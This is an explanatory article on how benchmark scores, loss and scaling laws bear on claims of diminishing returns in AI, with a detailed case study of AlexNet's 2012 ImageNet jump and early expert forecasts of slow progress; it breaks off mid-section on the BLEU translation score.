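# Diminishing returns in language understanding and computer vision, and what benchmark scores say about real capability

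## What progress means and how it is measured

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that interprets images, for example by naming the object in a photograph or spotting a tumour on a scan. Language understanding is the branch that interprets text. Researchers in both fields track progress through test scores. Since 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, observers have repeatedly announced diminishing returns based on those scores, meaning that each further unit of input (a year, a dollar, a researcher) produces less improvement than the one before.

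A flattening curve of benchmark scores can have several causes, which look the same on a chart. Progress in the field may have slowed. The test may be saturated, meaning that the best systems are so close to the highest achievable score that their results no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports saturation in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks. The scores may also be misleading, either because one point represents more ability at the top of the scale than in the middle, or because the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it never measured the ability people cared about.

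### How the scores come about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. The best-known one in vision is the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its classification task, which uses photographs from Flickr and search engines, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Entrants train their systems on labelled photographs, run them on test photographs, and send the results to a server for marking. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so nobody can do well by memorising them.

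A photograph labeled "sofa" may also show a dog, so a system gets five guesses per photograph to avoid failing it unfairly for naming the dog first. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which the correct label is not among the five guesses. The winning entry had a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and 11.7% in 2013.

Some language benchmarks work like a school exam. The one that comes up most often is MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 scored by the percentage of correct answers. The other common measure is loss, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, and researchers can check how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model is given the first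 three words, and researchers look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss (in full, cross-entropy loss) is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities across every token in a test text.

Suppose a model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, the same as if the model had picked each token from four equally likely options. Lower is better on both scales. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so people also call it log-perplexity.

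In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should use perplexity as a common measure. Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published the company's own figures, which put log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the best recent models. In perplexity, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.5 to less than 2.3. It is hard to tell from such numbers whether an improvement is large or small.

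Loss also describes a model only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, compares loss with a capability index, a single score that combines results on many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but index scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds the same gap between loss and capability among models whose weights anyone can download. With perplexity held constant, their index scores still rose about 52% as fast as the frontier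 of such models (range 35 to 75%).

### Points, errors and log error

Take an image classifier that scores 90% in its first year and then 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%.

| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | Log error (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | | 10% | −3.32 |
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 5% | −4.32 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | −5.32 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 1.25% | −6.32 |

Suppose an image classifier is tested on 10,000 photographs each year and gets 1,000 wrong, then 500, then 250, then 125. Each year's work removes half of the remaining errors. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, so progress measured in percentage points appears to slow, with each gain half the size of the last. On a scale of log error, the logarithm of the error rate, every halving is an equal step, so progress is a straight line. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, however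 well the research is going.

The same thing happened on ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues report that classification error almost halved between 2013 and 2014, a drop of less than six percentage points.

Measuring progress by log error assumes that a system could in principle reach zero errors, which isn't possible on many tests. Understanding AI, a newsletter, estimates that around 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, so a model can't fairly score much above 93%. It gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. How much progress slowed depends on the measure used. The gains fell from 2.3 points to 1.5, a clear slowdown. Total errors fell by 17% and then by 13%, a milder one. If the 6.5% that no model could fairly get right is excluded, errors fell by 32% and then by 31%, almost no slowdown. Three scores are weak evidence of a trend, and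 a different estimate of the faulty questions would change the last result somewhat.

### Compute and the scaling-law curve

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the training compute of leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, which is a four- to fivefold increase every year.

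A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's loss from its compute, its size or the amount of its training data. For compute, the general form is a power law:

loss = a × C^(−b) + irreducible loss

C is the training compute, and a and b are positive numbers that researchers estimate by training many models and fitting the curve to the results. The irreducible loss is the floor that remains however large the model is, because many words could follow a phrase like "I really like" and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) equates this floor with the entropy of natural text, roughly its built-in unpredictability. The other term, a × C^(−b), is the reducible loss, which more compute can lower.

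If the exponent b is, for example, 0.05 and the reducible loss is 1 at one unit of compute, the loss falls to 0.89 at ten units, 0.79 at a hundred and 0.71 at a thousand. The first tenfold increase adds nine units and removes 0.11. The second adds ninety and removes 0.10, so each added unit reduces the loss by about an eleventh as much as before. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. A different b would change these numbers, but for any positive b, each extra FLOP reduces the loss by less than the last one did. A scaling law therefore predicts diminishing returns on compute, and finding them is not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

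Progress can look slower than it is when the total loss nears its floor, the irreducible loss. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the total loss bends and seems to stall there, while the reducible loss keeps falling in a straight line. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), the power law often held to high precision even where the reducible loss was much smaller than the irreducible loss. This is an observed regularity that nobody has derived as a general law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ between experimental settings and treats the curve as a local model.

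### Four things people call diminishing returns

The form of diminishing returns that makes headlines is a fall in the number of points gained on a benchmark each year. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), yearly gains on MMLU shrink from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. They had to shrink because scores were already so close to the maximum.

A different claim is that models gain **fewer points per unit of compute** as compute grows. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two points. (The fitted curve levels off near 95%, so the ceiling again accounts for some of the slowdown.) CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar calculation for models that write programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million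 to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. CSET projected about 80% for a billion dollars and only 90% for a trillion. Both projected gains, however, amount to about a fifth fewer failures for every tenfold increase in spending.

Returns per FLOP can fall while yearly progress holds steady, because the supply of FLOPs grows and methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 2 to 22 months. At that rate, one FLOP achieves as much as 2.8 FLOPs did a year earlier. Combined with a fourfold yearly increase in compute, this gives developers the equivalent of about eleven times as much compute each year. With the illustrative b of 0.05, that removes about 11%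 of the reducible loss every year for as long as both trends continue. If developers froze their budgets and methods, yearly gains would stop even though the scaling curve had not changed. CSET's example shows how much methods can matter. The record pass rates were already above its trillion-dollar projection because users had found better ways of applying existing models.

**Less research progress per researcher**, or per research dollar, may not show in either kind of curve. If ten people halve the errors in one year, a hundred halve them again the next year and a thousand the year after, log error falls in a straight line while progress per person drops tenfold each year. *Humanity in the Age of AI* makes a claim of this type by comparing the shrinking MMLU gains with yearly research and development spending, which grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. By those figures, the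 gain per billion dollars fell roughly twentyfold, from about 0.3 points to 0.014. But this calculation measures progress in points on a test where almost none were left to gain, so it is weak evidence about research productivity.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research there. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can check only part of this because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Counting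 labour is also a problem, because AI systems now do some of the research. Progress per human researcher may rise sharply even if progress per unit of total labour, human and machine, does not.

**Less practical use per point** means that each further point of improvement is less useful to people. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) retells a story about airliners. They had become faster for so many years that in the 1960s some people expected commercial space travel next, and Boeing treated the 747 as a sideline to its supersonic aircraft. Airliners today fly no faster than the 747 did. Engineers could have kept making them faster, but airlines had little use for more speed.

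Each additional benchmark point can also become more useful as further gains get harder to make. CSET acknowledges that a relatively small improvement may "unlock" a valuable or risky capability. For example, a factory might have to recheck every part by hand until its inspection system makes no more than one error per thousand parts. Raising the system's accuracy from 50% to 99% would save almost no work, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% would end the rechecking. Similarly, in long tasks, one mistake can spoil everything after it, so a small gain in accuracy at each step can add a lot to a model's horizon length, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

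### Two disputes

One long-running dispute is about how fast AI is improving. Cal Newport argues in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that companies kept scaling up their models after GPT-4 but saw diminishing gains in capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, and that those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

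The other dispute is over whether progress comes mostly from a few large insights or from many small gains. OpenAI's loss curve can be read either way. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The faster fall could look like the result of a breakthrough. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks it more likely that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once.

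## The 2012 jump in image recognition

AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition is a common example of one large insight transforming a field. A team led by NEC had won the first competition in 2010 with a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the Xerox Research Centre Europe had won in 2011 with 25.8%. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, had an error of 16.4%, while the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%.

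In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also report a lower figure, 15.3%, for a version trained on extra ImageNet photographs from outside the competition set. Russakovsky and colleagues use 16.4% when they compare years, because the version with that score was trained on the same data the other teams had.

AlexNet's lead of almost ten points over the runner-up was too large to be luck. The 99.9% confidence interval for its error rate runs from 16.0% to 16.8%, and the runner-up's runs from 25.7% to 26.7%. On the 2010 test photographs, AlexNet had an error rate of 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published since, so an easier test doesn't explain the gap either.

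### How AlexNet worked

Earlier winners worked in two stages. A hand-designed program turned each photograph into a list of features, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. A separate learning program then sorted these lists into categories. AlexNet learned both stages from the raw pixel colours.

A neural network like AlexNet is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total to the next layer. AlexNet has eight layers and 60 million weights. During training, the network computes a probability for each of the 1,000 categories, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly to make the correct category more probable.

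The first five layers use convolution, in which a small filter slides across the image and applies the same weights at every position to compute a weighted sum. A filter that detects an edge in one corner of a photograph therefore also detects it in the others, and the network has far fewer weights to learn. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, and after training many of them responded to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. Depth also mattered, since removing any of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess, by about two percentage points.

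Each unit also passes its total through a simple function. Older networks often used the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large inputs and makes learning very slow. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a trial, a smaller network reached the same training error six times faster with ReLU than with the hyperbolic tangent.

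Even so, a network of this size was too slow to train on ordinary processors, so the team used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that perform many multiplications at once. Each GPU had only three gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network across two, which exchanged results at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

With 60 million weights and 1.2 million photographs, the network could easily have memorised its training set without learning anything that carried over to new photographs. Krizhevsky and his co-authors used two main remedies:

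- Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each photograph. They cut random 224-by-224-pixel squares out of 256-by-256-pixel images and mirrored them, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. They also varied the colours.
- Dropout switches off each unit in two of the layers with a probability of one half, at random, every time the network processes a training photograph. A unit's output therefore has to be useful in combination with many different sets of other units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

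For some of the other design choices, the team measured the effect on top-5 error.

| Change | Points of top-5 error removed |
|---|---|
| Averaging the predictions of five networks | 1.8 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test photograph | 1.3 |
| Using two GPUs, with twice as many filters per layer | 1.2 |
| Scaling each unit's output relative to its neighbours | 1.2 |
| Letting the regions that the network summarises overlap | 0.3 |

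None of these changes comes close to accounting for the ten-point gap. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, so it would have won easily without averaging over five copies. Most of the lead came from using a large, deep network, which ReLU, dropout, augmentation and GPUs made it possible to train.

### How much of it was new

Almost every technique in AlexNet predated it. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. Nair and Hinton published their work on ReLU in 2010, and researchers had been training on altered copies of images since at least 2003. Dropout was recent, but it came from the same laboratory as AlexNet. Dan Cireşan and colleagues had already trained deep convolutional networks on GPUs and won four image competitions with them between May 2011 and September 2012.

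The data and the chips had changed more than the methods. PASCAL VOC, the contest that ImageNet's organisers used as a model for their own, had fewer than 20,000 photographs in 2010, while ImageNet's had 1.46 million. The two GPUs used for training cost $500 each at launch. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

This suggests that AlexNet combined known methods with a large dataset and cheap compute. But the dataset and compute alone don't explain why it beat the other teams, which had the same photographs and could have bought the same chips. The University of Amsterdam had even used a GPU to train its 2011 entry for locating objects. In 2012 the five other teams had error rates between 26.2% and 34.5%, and most of them used refined versions of hand-designed features.

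The Toronto team realized that an old design would win if someone made it large enough, and proving this took skilled engineering. Cireşan's group was already winning smaller contests with a similar approach, so somebody else would probably have won ImageNet the same way within a few years.

### Measuring the jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to measure how unusual AlexNet was. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a discontinuity is a jump in a trend, sized in years of earlier progress:

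jump = (new progress ÷ earlier progress per year) − years that passed

The winning error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. In 2012, AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate. Only one year had passed, so the result was 2.9 years ahead of the earlier trend.

Raw error is unlikely to fall in a straight line, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* repeats the measurement using log error and the reciprocal of the error rate. The table shows the calculation from the yearly errors.

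| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Change 2010–11 | Change 2011–12 | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 |
| Log error (base 2) | −1.83 | −1.95 | −2.61 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

AlexNet's jump was equal to roughly 3, 4 or 6 years of progress. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred, so AlexNet's was neither. By comparison, nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive.

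The AlexNet figures are fragile because two earlier competitions give only one year-on-year change for estimating the previous rate of progress. AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the same formula would give about 8, 10 and 14 years on the three scales. At 24.6%, it would give about 1, 2 and 3 years. A difference of 1.2 points in one team's result therefore determines whether AlexNet counts as a discontinuity on two of the three scales. Without Xerox's winning entry, the best error rate in 2011 would have been Amsterdam's 31.0%, which was worse than the year before, so there would have been no progress to calculate a rate from.

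The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and 90 more in 2012. These changes matter less than the short baseline. If we use only results on the 2010 test photographs and count the 25.7% as the 2011 result, the jumps are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years.

The raw error scale also made the ten-year threshold impossible to reach in 2012. Error had been falling by 2.4 points a year and only 25.8 points remained, so even a perfect system would have scored a jump of 9.8 years. AlexNet would have needed an error of about 9.7% to reach the threshold on the log scale, and about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale.

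### A break, or the start of a faster trend

People who call AlexNet a historic break can point out that the older methods had stopped improving. The 2012 runner-up, at 26.2% error, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. If the runner-up was the best the field could do without AlexNet, progress from 2010 to 2012 was only one point a year, and AlexNet's lead over the runner-up equals about 10 years of progress in raw error, 13 in log error and 17 in the reciprocal of error. This comparison also has a weak baseline, but it is closer to what people mean when they say AlexNet changed the field.

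The other teams' reaction also supports them. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point" and report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. Between 2012 and 2013, Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. At least nine teams in 2013 beat AlexNet's 16.4%.

The argument that 2012 was not a break in the trend depends on the results from later years. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the 2015 winner's error, which extends the series by a year.

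| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall in log error (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.91 |

In percentage points, the error rate fell far more in 2012, the year of AlexNet, than in any other year, and the later gains look like diminishing returns. But the base-2 logarithm of the error rate, which falls by 1 each time errors halve, fell more in both 2014 and 2015 than in 2012. On that measure, 2012 looks like the first year of a faster trend.

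*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the same pattern in other technologies. For example, after a new class of superconductors appeared in 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity jumped and then kept rising much faster than before. Grace thinks such a technology may bring "a new rate of progress" more than a jump. The ImageNet results fit this well. AlexNet broke with earlier methods, and the pace of improvement changed with it, but most of the reduction in log error between 2011 and 2015 came after 2012.

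The classification dataset stayed the same from 2012, so the later gains didn't come from more training photographs. Clarifai averaged several large networks and chose their design by looking at what the layers of a trained network had learned to detect. GoogLeNet was deeper and wider than earlier networks without needing much more computation. In 2014 the organisers also ran a separate ranking for teams that used outside data, but the best entry there had an error of 11.4%, well behind GoogLeNet. ResNet added residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. These let engineers train much deeper networks. ResNet's error was also the first to fall below a trained human's, which was roughly 5%.

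Progress then slowed on both scales. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the 2017 winner, SENet, reached an error rate of 2.25%. Log error had fallen by 0.33 per year since ResNet, about a third of the 2015 figure. The classification contest ended in 2017.

### Better algorithms or more compute

Winning error rates don't separate the gains from better methods from the gains from more computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, separated the two by holding accuracy constant. They retrained AlexNet, which reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy as a single network, then trained later networks until each matched it. They calculated the computation used to train each network by multiplying the operations per photograph by the number of photographs in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

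By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law at its original rate would have made computing hardware 11 times cheaper.

| Network | Compute saved relative to AlexNet | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 times | 2.6 times |
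| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 times | 1.9 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 times | 1.2 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 times | 1.8 times |

These gains were repeated and moderate, and the largest came at the start. Hernandez and Brown attribute them mainly to five improvements: residual connections, sparser connections between units, batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network during training), automated searches for good designs, and better choices of network size. They ran only a few experiments to separate the effects, so the attribution is partly their judgement.

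The 44-fold figure depends on some details of the experiment. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that controls how fast the later networks learn often made them look two to four times more efficient. On the other hand, the comparison favored AlexNet because it was the only network tuned for that level of accuracy.

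The calculation also leaves out the 2012 jump because it starts with AlexNet. Nobody knows how much compute the 2011 methods would have needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, or whether they could have reached it at all. Hernandez and Brown think such first-time achievements probably account for more algorithmic progress than later reductions in compute do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises the opposite possibility, that research reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones.

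Private investment in AI start-ups also grew, from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Hernandez and Brown think this growth was probably important for keeping up the pace, so each halving may well have cost more than the one before.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object to using a single accuracy threshold. Older networks can reach a low threshold with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms seem to matter little, but they may never reach a high one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. In their own model, the estimated halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%.

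They instead fitted one formula to the published results of 124 image models:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. Both C and D grow with the actual amount used and with the calendar year, and the year stands in for better algorithms. For compute, the fitted equation is:

C = constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

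Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × 0.693, or 0.107, to C. Better algorithms add 0.159 a year, so they match the gain from doubling the compute in 0.107 ÷ 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also repeated the fit on many random resamples of the data, which gave an average of nine months and a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

That interval is very wide. At four months, one unit of compute would achieve as much as eight units did a year earlier, while at 25 months it would achieve only as much as 1.4 units did. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls within the interval, so the two estimates are consistent.

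Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit for an improvement by taking an older model and changing its year, compute and data one at a time to those of a newer model. Each factor's share depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged over all possible orders, a method known as Shapley values. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a version of the 2015 winner's design, algorithms account for 65% of the gain in accuracy and compute for 35%. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, a much larger later model, algorithms account for 34%, compute for 41% and data for 25%. Overall, better algorithms mattered about as much as more compute, but they mattered more in the early years.

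The method can't show whether progress came in jumps or steadily, because it assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to test this assumption. A few large advances could produce the same nine-month average as many small ones.

More recent research on language models casts doubt on a single rate of algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements. Most of the individual changes saved less than half of the compute. Combining them made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicted 21.7 times. This is a reason to be cautious about adding up the contributions of AlexNet's parts, or of later improvements in vision.

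The larger gains depended on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, two changes accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain (measured on a logarithmic scale). These were the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save proportionally more compute in large models than in small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also allows that savings may depend on scale, though its main estimate assumes they do not.

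If the same is true of image recognition, the 44-fold saving describes networks at AlexNet's modest accuracy and may understate the saving for larger ones. Some of the progress that Erdil and Besiroglu attribute to the passing of time may also have depended on growing compute budgets, since some of the better algorithms would have helped little without them. Gundlach and colleagues tested only language models, so their results cast doubt on the nine-month figure for vision but don't provide a replacement.

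## Early estimates of slow progress in language and vision, 2012–2019

Several well-informed people concluded that AI as a whole was progressing slowly while image recognition was improving at its fastest. The economist Robin Hanson began polling experts in 2012, the writer Sarah Constantin charted published results in 2017, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis explained in a 2019 interview what he thought the field still lacked. Their judgements can now be checked against what has happened since.

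### Hanson's survey of experts

In August 2012, shortly before AlexNet's victory, Hanson guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that AI research on probability, the area he knew best, had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. He had just come from a conference where the most impressive system wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true, and 7.9% both true and about something important in the video. Hanson thought this was a good result on a very hard problem.

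Over the next five years, he asked experts he met the same question. He asked them to judge their subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can pick out an area that happened to do well. These are the answers on language and vision, and one on reasoning by analogy.

| Expert | Date | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Human level if the pace holds |
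|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | October 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 2392 |
| Claire Cardie | October 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 2093 |
| Timothy Meese | September 2014 | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slowing | 2394 |
| Henry Kautz | April 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 2196 |

The last column applies Hanson's extrapolation. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance to human-level AI (HLAI) in 20 years, the rest takes 20/f − 20 years at the same rate, or 380 years for an answer of 5%. Hanson concluded that HLAI was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median of all his answers at 372 years from 2020.

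The survey is weak evidence about computer vision. Meese studies how people see, so his answer may not be about machines, and he reported a slowdown in the year the winning error on ImageNet almost halved. Peter Norvig of Google gave no percentage for language, but he told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go.

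AI Impacts counts three respondents who thought the pace was steady, four who thought it was rising, two who thought it was falling and six who gave no answer. The three who reported a steady pace, Hanson, Mitchell and Murray Shanahan, all answered in 2012. The four who saw acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them placed it within the previous two to five years. Progress may have sped up while the survey was under way, although four people in different subfields are too few to be sure.

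### Why the extrapolation fails

Dividing the remaining distance by the past rate assumes that the rate will stay constant, which is what people who expect faster or slower progress disagree about. Kautz's answer shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. Suppose half of his 10% came in the last five years. If language research kept to that pace of one percentage point a year, it would reach human level in 2106 instead of 2196. If the pace instead doubled every five years, it would get there in 2032. An answer of "10%, and accelerating" is compatible with all three dates.

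Past progress also depended on growing inputs. The compute available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before the survey. Another 372 years of such growth would multiply it by about 10^56, and all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth couldn't power that much ordinary computing. So either compute stops growing long before the forecast date, and the old rate of progress may not last, or the later part of the distance takes far less time than the earlier part. Someone who thinks progress was limited by ideas rather than compute can reject this argument, and Davis's view, described below, is close to that.

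The estimate "5% of the way" also has no unit. Even on ImageNet, which had an exact measure and a known human score, the result depended on the scale. The fall in the winning error between 2010 and 2011 covered 10% of the distance to human level in percentage points but only 5% in log error. Hanson's method would have predicted human-level performance in about 2020 on the first scale and about 2029 on the second. ResNet reached it in 2015. Precise measurement wouldn't have made the forecast accurate, because the rate of progress changed.

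In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question. The median of the 107 usable answers was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. Part of this gap comes from differences in the respondents' experience. Of all respondents, 67% said progress was accelerating.

| Respondents to the 2016 survey | Number | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
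| Less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |

Hanson deliberately chose veterans. AI Impacts suggests that most progress may have been recent, in which case people with long careers would have averaged it with many slow years. It also acknowledges that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. But even the eight veterans in the 2016 survey gave a median estimate less than half as long as that of Hanson's group.

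Hanson's respondents were probably right that machines in 2012 were far from human ability in most of these subfields. The forecast went wrong by assuming that progress could not exceed its twenty-year average rate. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says she was surprised that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI this far: "I never would've dreamed it." She still thinks that researchers lack good ways to measure what the systems understand.

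### Constantin's trends

In 2017 Constantin used charts of test results, rather than expert opinion, to examine whether deep learning (training many-layered neural networks such as AlexNet) had pushed performance above its earlier trend. She saw a clear jump in image recognition in 2012, followed by levelling off as systems approached human accuracy. Speech recognition had made a similar jump in 2011.

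She later withdrew the claim that progress in vision was slowing. After readers pointed out that accuracy has a ceiling, she redrew the ImageNet chart using log error, and it showed roughly steady progress from 2010 to 2016, with a break in 2012. She then collected results on six image datasets, and log error improved on all but possibly one.

The exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Error on it fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to about 0.4% within five years, then took roughly another fifteen years to reach 0.21%. Progress slowed even when measured by log error. But MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the best system got only 21 wrong, which left researchers little to improve. Using log error therefore supported the claim of steady progress in vision as a whole, but not on every benchmark.

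Constantin's findings on language were different, and she didn't withdraw them. She looked at three tasks with a long enough history to chart:

- On analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, scores had risen steadily to about the level of the average applicant. None of the systems used deep learning.
- In question answering, where a system picks the sentence that answers a question, the visible jump came around 2006. Neural networks arrived in 2014 and did little better than the best systems of the year before.
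- In paraphrase detection, where a system decides whether two passages mean the same thing, the record belonged to matrix factorisation, an older statistical technique.

This was a fair reading of the results. She also speculated, wrongly as it turned out, that deep learning might suit sights and sounds better than symbols and concepts, which would explain why language remained hard to automate.

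### Translation and the BLEU score

Translation was the hardest case to judge, because the usual measure, BLEU, is a poor guide to meaning. BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations and scores the overlap from 0 to 1:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human version, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to sequences of four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as the human translator used it. The brevity penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short.

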